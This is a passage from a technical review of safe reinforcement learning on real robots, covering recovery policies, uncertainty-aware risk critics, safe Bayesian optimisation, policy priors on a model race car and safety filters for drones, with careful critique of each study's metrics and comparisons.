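Discarding risky actions helps only if the policy also proposes a good alternative. An arm already close to an obstacle may need to back away, but a policy trained to reach the target is unlikely to propose that. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward, while the recovery policy picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not it helps with the task.

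At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimate is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On the surgical arm, the threshold was 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.55, the recovery policy should take over about five steps before a certain collision. The critic's risk estimates account for these takeovers, so an action gets a low estimate if the recovery policy can usually rescue the robot afterward.

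Before the robot began learning the task, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded violations for the critic by placing the robot at random positions and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. They trained the critic and the recovery policy on these recordings, then kept updating both while the robot learned. They measured the effect of each stage in a simulated task in which a gripper had to pull one block out from among others without toppling any. Skipping the initial training made the results much worse, while freezing the critic and recovery policy after it worsened them far less. The recordings held 20,000 steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results.

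A subtler problem is what the task policy should learn from a step where the recovery policy overrides it. Suppose the task policy proposes moving the arm left, towards an obstacle, and the recovery policy moves it right. If the algorithm records a move to the right, the task policy learns only what moving right does. Its estimate of the reward for moving left stays as high as before, so it proposes the same move next time.

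Recovery RL instead relabels the step, recording the proposed move to the left together with what happened when the arm moved right. The task policy then learns that proposing "left" at this point brings the arm no closer to the target. In effect, the recovery policy becomes part of the environment in which the task policy trains. The safety critic still trains on the action that the arm carried out, because it has to predict the effects of real movements. In the simulated block task, the robot rarely succeeded without relabelling.

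With relabelling, however, the task policy learns that moving left is useless but not that it is dangerous, so the finished policy is not guaranteed to be safe without the recovery policy. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several alternatives: adding a penalty to the proposed action, as Yang and colleagues did on their walking robot; recording only the executed action; or recording both actions. The choice also depends on the algorithm. Daneshmand and colleagues consider relabelling sound for Recovery RL, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, but not for PPO.

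### Two millimetres from the target

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for laboratory research. Its arms are delicate and expensive, and the cables that drive them make their movements slightly imprecise. Starting from either of two positions, the arm had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red plastic obstacles. The policy's only input was a small image from an overhead camera. A separate network detected collisions from the robot's joint readings, and each collision ended the trial.

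The team ran Recovery RL, standard training and a Lagrangian method three times each. The Lagrangian method used the same critic as Recovery RL to penalise risk but had no recovery policy. For both of these methods, the team first trained the critic on 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which contained a violation. Standard training did not use these recordings, so only Recovery RL and the Lagrangian method can be compared on the same information about danger.

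Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. It generally had both more successes and fewer violations than either alternative. Standard training never made progress from the harder starting position. Every collision ended the trial, so a robot that kept hitting obstacles had little chance to discover what lay beyond them. The methods ranked the same in a second experiment, where the arm had to avoid an invisible zone instead of physical obstacles.

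The measure behind the factor of three is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

with both counts running from the start of training. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. Four invented training runs show what the ratio can hide:

| Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 9 | 10.1 |

Under the ratio of successes to violations, a robot that never moves scores the same as one that succeeds 50 times and crashes 50 times. A robot with 10 successes and no collisions can beat one with 100 successes and many collisions, but a single collision would halve the first robot's score. A threefold improvement could mean three times the successes, a third of the violations, or some mixture. The ratio also counts a light touch the same as a broken instrument, and leaves out the violations that the team caused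 on purpose to train the critic. It covers all of training, so it doesn't measure how good the final policy is. Thananjeyan and colleagues also plot successes and violations separately, but they tuned every method, including their own, to maximise the ratio, which favours caution.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also left the simplest safety method, a fixed penalty for each violation, out of the hardware test. They had included it in their simulations because it worked surprisingly well despite its simplicity.

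Later work can learn most from which policy was in control when the collisions happened. In most of the simulated tasks, it was usually the recovery policy, so the critic had detected the danger but recovery failed. On the physical arm, every violation happened while the task policy was in control. The critic had rated those actions as safe, so it did not trigger the recovery policy.

### Fewer failures, but not faster learning

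To improve on the critic, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, trained a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change over the next few steps. They triggered the recovery policy when the predicted steps contained too much risk. When they replaced the world model with Recovery RL's critic in simulation, failures increased in all four tasks. In a ball-kicking task, the number of trials with a failure rose from 879 to 1,687.

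They also ran their method on a physical Franka arm. The robot began with a policy learned from human demonstrations, then improved it over 50 trials of reinforcement learning. Operators also demonstrated failures and recoveries, for a total of 30 to 60 minutes of demonstrations per task. They compared the method with the same learner without a recovery policy.

Li and colleagues report 73.1 per cent fewer failures and an average performance improvement of 11.3 per cent. They count each failing step as a failure, so one long collision can add more to the total than several short ones. The average reward before and after training was as follows.

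| Task | Standard learner | With recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push an object past a wall | 343 to 369 | 350 to 364 |
| Push an object past a moving obstacle | 263 to 308 | 321 to 385 |
| Kick a ball into a target area | 513 to 616 | 579 to 639 |

The 11.3 per cent matches the method's average gain over its own starting point. The standard learner's gain, calculated the same way, is 15.0 per cent. With the recovery policy, the robot finished ahead on two of the three tasks, but it had started ahead on all three. These initial differences may be chance, because rewards before training varied widely, with standard deviations of 120 to 150 points. The experiment is good evidence that a recovery policy can prevent failures on a real arm without hurting the final result much, but not that the robot learns faster with one.

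### When the critic has too little evidence

A conventional critic outputs one number for any input, even an unfamiliar one, so a risk estimate of 0.1 may be based on thousands of similar recorded steps or almost none. Srinivasan and colleagues had identified unfamiliar inputs as a problem for future work. *SEVI* (safe evidential real-world reinforcement learning; Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this problem by having the critic also estimate how much evidence supports each risk estimate.

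The SEVI critic outputs four numbers for each proposed action. One, $m$, gives the estimated risk. The other three, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, give the uncertainty of that estimate:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

Here $\nu$ acts like a count of earlier observations behind the estimate. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, for instance, the uncertainty is 0.5 if $\nu$ is 1 and 0.05 if $\nu$ is 10. The network doesn't actually count observations. It learns to output these numbers through a training penalty that grows with the error of the estimate and, for a given error, with the amount of evidence the numbers imply.

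The recovery policy takes over if either number is too high:

$$Q_{\text{risk}} \ge \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}} \ge \tau_{\text{epi}}$$

For the USB task, Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed trials recorded beforehand to set the risk threshold $\tau_{\text{risk}}$ to 0.65 and the uncertainty threshold $\tau_{\text{epi}}$ to 0.45. A rule like Recovery RL's with the same risk threshold would allow an action with an estimated risk of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.5, but SEVI would not. The discount factor here is 0.99, so a violation several seconds away still counts for more than half its full value in the risk estimate. This makes the risk threshold less lax than it looks beside the 0.05 used on the surgical arm.

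To check that the uncertainty reflects missing data, the team recorded 200 failures in which the robot got stuck between the video ports beside the USB slot. They trained critics on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of these recordings and tested them on 50 more failures in the same place. Critics trained on more recordings had lower uncertainty.

An older way to measure uncertainty is to train several critics and see how much they disagree. With five critics, this took 8.2 milliseconds per action on the USB task, against 2.6 for SEVI. Either method would be fast enough, since the robot takes ten actions per second and has 100 milliseconds for each, though Shithil and Liu present SEVI's speed as an advantage. Accuracy is a better argument for SEVI. On recorded USB trials, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe trials and its accuracy on unsafe ones, was 0.84, against 0.79 for the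 five critics and 0.70 for a conventional critic.

SEVI's recovery policy learned from 200 demonstrations in which an operator steered the arm out of near-failures, and it stayed fixed while the robot practised. SEVI stores the action that the arm carried out, rather than relabelling it as Recovery RL does. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' simulation, storing the executed action led to almost no successes. The USB robot still learned, perhaps because it also had 50 demonstrations of the complete task and so did not have to discover good actions by itself. Shithil and Liu did not compare the two ways of recording actions.

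### Nine hours per method with a USB plug

A Franka arm had up to 12 seconds per trial to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a computer's motherboard. Excessive contact force or entry into a forbidden region of the board counted as an unsafe event, and a continuous event counted once. The team trained the robot with each of six methods in three separate three-hour sessions, 54 robot-hours in all, and tested the final policy from each session in 50 trials.

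The standard method was SERL, a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots that mixes demonstrations with the robot's own experience. The team also ran plain soft actor-critic (SAC) and a version with a penalty for violations (SAC-C). Unlike the original SQRL, the "SQRL-style" method in the table has a recovery policy. It is the same one SEVI uses, but a conventional critic's estimate of risk triggers it.

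| Method | Protection during training | Success | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | None | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 56 ± 7 |
| SAC | None | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 49 ± 4 |
| SAC-C | Penalty for violations | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 37 ± 6 |
| SQRL-style | Recovery policy, triggered by risk | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 35 ± 3 |
| SEVI without uncertainty | Recovery policy, triggered by risk | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 32 ± 5 |
| SEVI | Recovery policy, triggered by risk or uncertainty | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 15 ± 4 |

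Unsafe events happened about every three minutes with SERL and every twelve with SEVI, a reduction of 73 per cent. The three cruder safety methods reduced unsafe events by 34 to 43 per cent compared with SERL, but none of them raised the success rate.

The cruder methods look better in other comparisons. SAC-C appears to be SAC with the penalty added, and if so, the penalty raised success from 0.61 to 0.70. In two simulated tasks, pulling a block from a stack and placing a nut on a peg, the penalty and the SQRL-style method both had higher success than SERL. On the block task, the SQRL-style method reached 0.75, against 0.67 for SERL. A crude safety method can therefore help learning on some tasks, though it did not improve on SERL with the USB plug.

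The second threshold seems to account for most of SEVI's advantage. Without it, SEVI's critic did about as well as a conventional one when both used the same recovery policy. One likely reason for the advantage is that SEVI's alarms were more accurate. On recorded USB trials, SEVI detected 82 per cent of the unsafe ones and raised false alarms on 14 per cent of the safe ones, compared with 58 and 19 per cent for the conventional critic. Missed alarms let accidents happen, and false alarms interrupt attempts that might have succeeded. With a poor critic, these interruptions may cancel out the benefit of fewer accidents.

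It is less clear whether the robot learned a better policy or just had better help. In a further test, Shithil and Liu say they kept the task policy fixed and changed only the rule for handing control to the recovery policy. Adding the uncertainty threshold raised success from 0.64 to 0.82 with one kind of recovery movement and to 0.83 with another. If "fixed" means the trained weights were the same, the gain came from rescues during the test rather than better learning. A trial of the finished task policy with the recovery policy switched off would settle this, but they do not report one. The question matters less to a factory that would leave the safety system running than to one that wants to use the task policy alone.

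### How strong the comparison is

The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 150 test trials per method were independent, the 12-point gap between SEVI and SERL would be about two and a half times its standard error. The success rates of all six methods varied between sessions by only 3 or 4 points, less than the 5 to 7 points expected from 50 independent trials. Repeating the same starting positions could explain this. But the result comes from one task on one arm, and the team that invented SEVI also set up all the alternatives. Shithil and Liu do not say, for example, how they chose the penalty for SAC-C, and the choice of penalty had a large effect in the simulations of walking robots.

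Standard training has also done better elsewhere. *SERL* (2024), the paper that introduced the package, reports that a robot at another university learned in 19 minutes to insert a peg and then succeeded in all 100 trials. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a method in which a person corrects the robot during training. A robot trained this way took 2.5 hours to learn to pick up and insert a USB plug with 100 per cent success. The person in effect acts as the recovery policy, so HIL-SERL is an alternative way to get the benefits of SEVI, but it requires someone's constant attention.

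These figures come from different set-ups, which greatly affect the results. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026), HIL-SERL took about five hours on another USB task, twice as long as in the original paper. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SERL trained for only eight minutes on a USB task and then succeeded in 20 of 50 trials. A success rate of 0.71 after three hours is therefore not obviously too low for SERL, but it leaves more room for improvement than in a laboratory where standard training already reaches 100 per cent.

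The more serious problem is that SEVI started with more data than SERL. Both had the 50 demonstrations of the complete task, but SEVI also had labelled examples of failure and the 200 recovery demonstrations, which take an operator's time to record. A fairer test would have given SERL the recovery demonstrations too, since it can learn from such recordings. Some of SEVI's advantage may therefore come from the extra data rather than the safety system. The comparison with the SQRL-style method is fairer because that method used the same recovery policy and the same kind of safety labels as SEVI. In that comparison, SEVI reduced unsafe events from 35 to 15.

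Someone also has to produce the failures. SEVI had 41 fewer unsafe events per session than SERL, but it needed 50 recorded failures just to set its thresholds, and more to train its critic. An operator can cause these failures gently and under supervision, so they may do less damage than accidents during exploration. The recordings can also be reused, and SEVI avoided about 123 unsafe events over the three sessions. But for a single three-hour session, the robot might have failed fewer times with standard training, counting the recorded failures.

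SEVI does not guarantee safety either, as Shithil and Liu acknowledge. The 15 remaining events per session happened on the board that the critic had trained on. When the team moved the cables and put unfamiliar objects around the slot, changes that could happen on any workbench, the critic detected only 57 per cent of unsafe trials, down from 82. That was still better than the conventional critic's 51 per cent.

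## A model race car that explores from a cautious starting policy

The surgical arm and the USB arm learned what was dangerous from recorded failures, and both still had accidents during training. Another line of research tries to guarantee safety before the robot starts to learn. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requires prior knowledge about the robot, because without it nobody can rule out that a policy's first action might be disastrous. The first of these methods to run on a real robot started from one safe setting of a simple controller. More recent ones start from a whole policy that is cautious but performs poorly.

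### Tuning a drone without trying a bad setting

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a small commercial drone with four rotors. The controller set the pitch angle by multiplying the drone's distance from its target by one number and its speed by another, then adding the results. The team divided the range of these two numbers, called gains, into 10,000 combinations, including some that would certainly cause a crash. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and large errors or strong control inputs lowered its score.

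The algorithm, SafeOpt, predicts the score of every combination with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near combinations that the drone has already tried and large far from them. A combination $a$ counts as safe if

$$\mu(a) - 2\sigma(a) \ge J_{\min}$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the predicted score, $\sigma(a)$ is its standard deviation and $J_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable score. Suppose the threshold is 5. A combination with a predicted score of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 is safe, because 8 − 2 is 6. One with a predicted score of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 is not, although its prediction is better.

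The drone tries only safe combinations of gains. The algorithm narrows these to combinations that might be the best and combinations that might show others to be safe. It then picks the most uncertain one. The safe region therefore grows outwards from the starting gains. In 30 trials, the drone never used a combination that scored below the threshold, and it ended with much better gains than it started with. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses the same kind of model without the safety rule. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that it would have started with the most uncertain combination, which makes the drone unstable.

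The safety of this procedure depends on how quickly the score can change from one combination to the next. The team set this rate by hand, assuming that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could lead to a very different score. If the true score dropped more steeply, the model could label a dangerous combination safe. The margin of two standard deviations is a convention that *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) describes as widely used, but a formula in Vignola and colleagues' proofs gives a margin of at least 2.8 standard deviations for 95 per cent confidence.

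Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to handle separate safety limits in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016). SafeOpt works well for a handful of gains but does not scale to a neural network. With 100 values per gain, two gains have 10,000 combinations and ten have $10^{20}$, while a policy network has thousands of weights. The method also reduces each five-second flight to a single score, even though the drone recorded its position and speed hundreds of times during it. A method that learns how the robot moves can use all those measurements.

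### Who drives, and when

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) takes this second approach. Its algorithm learns a model of the robot's movements and uses it to make plans that are optimistic about what the robot might discover and pessimistic about safety. Under certain assumptions, the robot provably stays safe during learning and reaches a nearly optimal policy in finite time. However, the algorithm first explores without regard to the task, so the robot may perform badly until that phase ends.

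*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich, introduces SOOPER, a method that removes the separate exploration phase. SOOPER starts with a safe policy prior, a policy that already meets the safety limit but earns less reward than it could. This policy can come from a simulator. For most of its simulated tests, the team trained the policy on many variations of the simulated physics and made it cautious by adding a penalty wherever the variations disagreed about what would happen next. The policy can also come from recorded data, with a similar penalty for actions that the data do not cover well.

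The robot then trains a new policy using an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each predict the next state. As with the five critics on the USB task, their disagreement, $\sigma$, measures what the robot has not yet learned.

Safety takes the form of a CMDP, with a budget $d$ for the expected cost of each episode. Before the new policy takes an action, the algorithm estimates the future cost of taking that action and then following the prior for the rest of the episode:

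$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\,\bigl(c_k + \kappa\,\sigma_k\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $c_k$ is the cost $k$ steps from now, $\sigma_k$ is the disagreement at that step, and $\kappa$ determines how much the disagreement adds to the estimate. The estimate is pessimistic because it treats uncertainty as if it were cost. The new policy may act at step $t$ only if

$$C_t + \gamma^{t} Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

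where $C_t$ is the discounted cost that the robot has already incurred in this episode. Otherwise the prior takes over.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has already incurred a cost of 4. If the discounted estimate of future cost is 5, the total is 9 and the new policy continues. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the prior takes over. The estimate of 7 might consist of 4 for expected collisions and 3 for uncertainty. After more driving in that part of the arena, the uncertainty might fall to 1, which would lower the estimate to 5. The new policy could then take the action that the algorithm had previously blocked. As uncertainty falls, the robot gradually gains more freedom within the same budget.

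Once the prior takes over, it keeps control until the end of the episode. The recovery policies on the walking robot and the arms instead returned control after the danger had passed. SOOPER's rule is simpler to analyse, but it prevents the car from practising the new policy for the rest of the episode.

### Practising inside the learned model

Between drives, the new policy trains on simulated episodes generated by the ensemble. Simulated crashes do no damage, so this training uses no safety constraint. Instead, an episode ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would have collected from that point.

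If the prior would earn 3 more points by taking a long way round the obstacles, a new policy that triggers the takeover gets only those 3 points. Training favours another route if it stays within the budget and earns 6, but if no such route exists, the policy loses little by letting the prior drive. The new policy therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can do better on its own. Because the prior's expected reward determines what a takeover is worth, SOOPER doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier or the fixed takeover penalty in Yang and colleagues' method.

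Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings in two simulated tasks, driving a car among obstacles and swinging up a pole on a cart. Costs remained high because the policy got no signal that it was triggering the prior. With the early endings, costs decreased and the prior took over less and less often. They also tried keeping the takeover rule but training the new policy with CRPO, an existing algorithm for CMDPs. The takeover rule still kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly and earned less reward than it did with the early endings.

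During simulated practice, the policy also earns a bonus proportional to the disagreement between the networks, which sends the robot to places where it can learn something. An ordinary learner explores to find more reward, but a safe learner may also need to explore areas with little reward. The best route may pass through an area that the algorithm still rates as too risky, and the robot may need data from nearby before it can use that route. The robot misses such routes if the bonus is too small and wastes episodes on irrelevant places if it is too large. In the pole task, a medium-sized bonus worked best.

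### What the theorems promise

Under the first theorem, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that following the prior alone from the start would stay within the budget. Before each action by the new policy, the algorithm checks that the prior could take over afterwards and still finish within the budget. If an action fails the check, the prior takes over immediately, in a situation that the previous check already covered.

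This guarantee is stricter than those for Lagrangian methods that let a careful trial offset a dangerous one. But it still limits only expected cost, so a single episode can exceed the limit by chance. The probability $\delta$ applies to the whole training run. With $\delta = 0.05$, the learned models could be badly wrong in up to one run in twenty, and the guarantee would not cover those runs.

The second theorem concerns how much reward the robot gives up while learning. The regret of an episode is the difference between the reward of the best safe policy and the reward the robot's current policy earns on average. Over $N$ episodes, the total regret is at most proportional to

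$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the robot's movements from the data. If $\Gamma$ were constant, 100 times as many episodes would increase the bound only tenfold, so the average regret per episode would fall to a tenth. As and colleagues had guaranteed only that the final policy would be good. The new theorem also covers the reward earned along the way.

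However, $\Gamma$ grows with the amount of data, and the average regret shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of the number of episodes. It does so for very smooth systems, but not for all the systems engineers might want to model. The theorem also leaves out the constants, which can be enormous, so it is little help in predicting how well a car will drive after a few dozen episodes.

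### How well the assumptions fit a real car

The theorems require a prior policy that is safe under every initially plausible model of the robot. If the policy comes from a simulator, someone has to know how much the simulator can differ from the real car. Underestimating that difference would make the policy look safer than it is, and the first drive on the real car would be the first test of its safety.

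The second theorem also requires that the prior have no higher expected future cost than the best safe policy from every state, including states the prior would never reach by itself. A prior trained to drive slowly might have to brake from full speed just in front of an obstacle. If it does this badly, the estimated cost is high and the prior takes over earlier. The car remains safe, but it may never be allowed to drive fast near the obstacle. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that the method then finds only the best policy among those that the prior can safely back up. A poor prior can therefore limit the final policy as well as the early episodes.

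Another assumption is that the learned models are calibrated, meaning the true movement always lies within a known number of standard deviations of the prediction. Gaussian processes can be proven to meet this condition if the system is smooth enough. There is no such proof for ensembles of neural networks, because all the networks can make the same wrong prediction. The team found the uncertainty estimates reliable on the tasks they tried, but this doesn't guarantee that the estimates will be reliable on new ones.

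The proof also sets the weight $\kappa$ that turns disagreement into cost:

$$\kappa = \bar{C}\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is at least the highest possible cost per step, $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations in the calibration assumption, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the size of the random noise. With $\bar{C} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma_{\text{noise}} = 0.1$, the weight is 5,940. A disagreement of 0.001, a hundredth of the noise, would add almost 6 to the estimated cost at each step. Two such steps would exceed a budget of 10, so the prior would control the car nearly all the time. In practice, the researchers set the weight themselves. In the pole task, raising it made the robot keep to the limit more consistently but reduced the reward.

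The theorems also assume that the next state, the reward and the cost vary smoothly, changing by at most a known multiple of any change in state or action. The team's car task does not meet this condition. Its cost is the car's kinetic energy at each step inside an obstacle's boundary, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. When the car crosses an obstacle's boundary, the cost jumps from zero to the full kinetic energy, as abruptly as in a real collision.

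Finally, the theorems assume that random noise follows a bell curve and is added to the next state. Wendl and colleagues tested a different kind of noise in simulation, disturbing the actions, which range from −1 to 1, with evenly distributed noise of up to 0.25. The robots still met the constraint in every task, even though their priors had been trained without this noise. The method can therefore tolerate some departures from its assumptions, but a team with a new robot would have to test which ones.

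### Against other safe learners in simulation

The main simulated comparison covered five tasks. To imitate a sim-to-real gap, the team trained each prior on altered physics, such as a different pole length. For the car, they used a simple model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground, then continued training in a more realistic one. Every method started with the same prior:

- SAILR has a backup policy that intervenes when an action looks risky. Like SOOPER, it ends an episode at each intervention, but people have to choose the penalty.
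- CRPO optimises reward when the policy is within its limit and reduces cost when it is not.
- Primal-dual learning is the Lagrangian method.

SOOPER met the constraint throughout training in all five tasks. In each task, its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that met the constraint. Wendl and colleagues ran each method five times per task. They usually measured cost as an average over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

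A further experiment showed that the prior helps the robot learn the task as well as protecting it. A simulated robot had to find a goal half as wide as the one its prior had been trained on. One version started its new policy as a copy of the prior and used a hand-written braking manoeuvre as the backup. It met the constraint but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Two versions that learned the new policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even though one of them used the full prior as its backup.

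These comparisons show that SOOPER is a good choice for someone who has already decided to use a safety method. None of them included standard reinforcement learning, so they do not measure what the robot gains or loses by using a safety method.

### Two experiments on the real car

For the hardware test, Wendl and colleagues used a fast remote-controlled car that received a new command 60 times per second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Delays in the steering, the throttle and the cameras that tracked the car made this harder. The prior came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and training then continued on the real car. They ran the experiment five times, each with a different random seed. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as with the prior, and it met the safety constraint throughout.

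The car could double its reward without doubling its speed. It earned one point for each unit of distance it moved towards the goal and one for every step it spent close to the goal, minus small penalties for large or abrupt commands. If the distances were in metres, driving 3 metres closer earned 3 points, while one second at the goal earned about 60. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from arriving earlier or from reaching the goal in more episodes.

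The car could touch a tyre and stay within its safety budget, because the cost depended on kinetic energy and a gentle touch added much less cost than a crash at full speed. The reported costs are also averages over the five runs, so the average could be within budget even if one run went far over it. With a budget of 10, for example, four runs at a cost of 5 and one at 20 would average 8.

In a second experiment, the team derived the prior from recorded data. They drove the car with the simulator-trained policy for 25,000 steps, about ten minutes, and trained a cautious policy on the recordings. They then improved this policy on the car with SOOPER, again with five seeds. The car again improved and met the constraint. Starting from data removes the need for an accurate simulator at this stage, but the data still came from a policy trained in a simulator.

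The two experiments are good evidence that a real robot can improve considerably from a cautious start while its average cost stays within a limit. But neither ran another learner on the car for comparison, so they do not show that the car had fewer collisions than it would have had with standard training. A standard learner that began with the same prior might have hit the tyres repeatedly, or it might have stayed within the budget because it started with a careful policy. It might also have reached the same reward sooner. The simulation results make repeated collisions seem the more likely outcome, since costs stayed high when the team removed the early endings, but that version was not a standard learner.

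### A less cautious learner on the same kind of car

Vignola and colleagues, including several of SOOPER's developers, later made a hardware comparison that comes closer. They argue that penalties like SOOPER's can make a robot too cautious and that its exploration bonus is hard to tune. Their method, SBSRL, draws several plausible models of the robot and requires the policy to stay within the cost limit in all of them. Instead of using a bonus, it sets a minimum for how much each episode is expected to teach the robot. If the policy with the highest expected reward already meets this minimum, the robot uses that policy.

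Starting from recorded drives, SBSRL trained a remote-controlled car that also ran at 60 commands per second. A second learner, trained for comparison, applied the cost limit only to the average of its cost estimates and ignored the disagreement between them. Over three runs per method, SBSRL improved on the car's starting policy and remained safe, while the less cautious learner had higher costs during training. This is direct evidence that accounting for uncertainty can reduce harm on a real robot. But both learners had a cost limit, so the experiment doesn't compare SBSRL with standard training.

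Both methods also require someone or something to return the car to its starting position after each episode. This is easy with a model car, and so is recovering from a collision with a tyre. Researchers could therefore easily run the missing comparison, using the same car and prior but with the cost limit and the takeover rule switched off.

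## A small drone trained with its safety filter switched on

The model race car learned under a takeover rule that was active from its first drive. Engineers can also add a safety filter after training, between the finished policy and the motors. This is convenient because the policy can come from any learning algorithm. But in experiments with drones, legged robots and simulated cars, policies trained without a filter often did worse once engineers added one.

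### Shields and safe continuations

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a filter, which they call a shield, from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The learner looks for the schedule that uses the least energy within these rules.

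The algorithm works out which actions are safe by treating the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4. Otherwise the learner is free to experiment. The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the real tank can do. If the inflow were 3 litres per second, for example, the 93-litre limit would be too high.

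A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement also works with a policy that has already been trained. During training, though, the algorithm has to record some reward for the blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider recording either a penalty or the reward that followed the replacement. The shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because a penalty discourages unsafe proposals but may not eliminate them, and without a penalty nothing trains the policy to avoid them.

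A drone's position and rotor thrusts vary continuously, so nobody can list every case in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, check each action while the robot is running. Their predictive safety filter looks for a plan that starts with the proposed action, respects all limits for the next $N$ steps and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe. If such a plan exists, the robot executes the action. If not, the filter picks the nearest action that does have a safe continuation:

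$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_{\text{policy}} - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathbb{X},\;\; u_i \in \mathbb{U},\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}$$

$u_{\text{policy}}$ is the proposed action, $f$ is the model of the robot, $x_i$ and $u_i$ are the planned states and actions, $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ are the sets of permitted states and actions, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the safe region where the plan must end. The robot executes only $u_0$, and the filter then repeats the calculation from the new state.

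Suppose a drone may tilt by at most 14 degrees, which lets it brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared. At a speed of 2 metres per second, it needs 0.8 metres to stop. If the drone is one metre from a wall and the policy's next action is to keep flying towards it, the filter leaves that action unchanged. At 0.8 metres, only full braking can prevent a collision, so the filter overrides any other action. A filter that checked only one step ahead would intervene too late for the drone to stop before the wall.

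If the filter finds no new plan, the robot follows the rest of the last valid one, which still leads to the safe region. This depends on how well the model predicts the robot's movements. When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits by a margin that grows along the plan. Even so, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make such a filter fail. They therefore add a second calculation with soft limits, which a plan may exceed with a penalty. This calculation always has a solution, which steers the robot back towards states where the original filter works.

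### A policy that pushes against its filter

If a drone earns reward for following a path whose far end lies 5 centimetres outside the permitted area, a policy trained without a safety filter learns to fly there. If a filter is added after training, the policy still commands a forward tilt near the boundary, and the filter changes it to braking. Once the drone has slowed enough, a forward tilt is briefly safe again, so the filter lets the next command through and soon has to brake again. This rapid switching, called chattering, makes the flight jerky and inefficient.

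The drone also follows the path less closely than it could. The filter makes the smallest change to the current action, which may not be the change that loses the least reward over the whole flight. Turning a little earlier might be better, but nothing in training taught the policy to do so.

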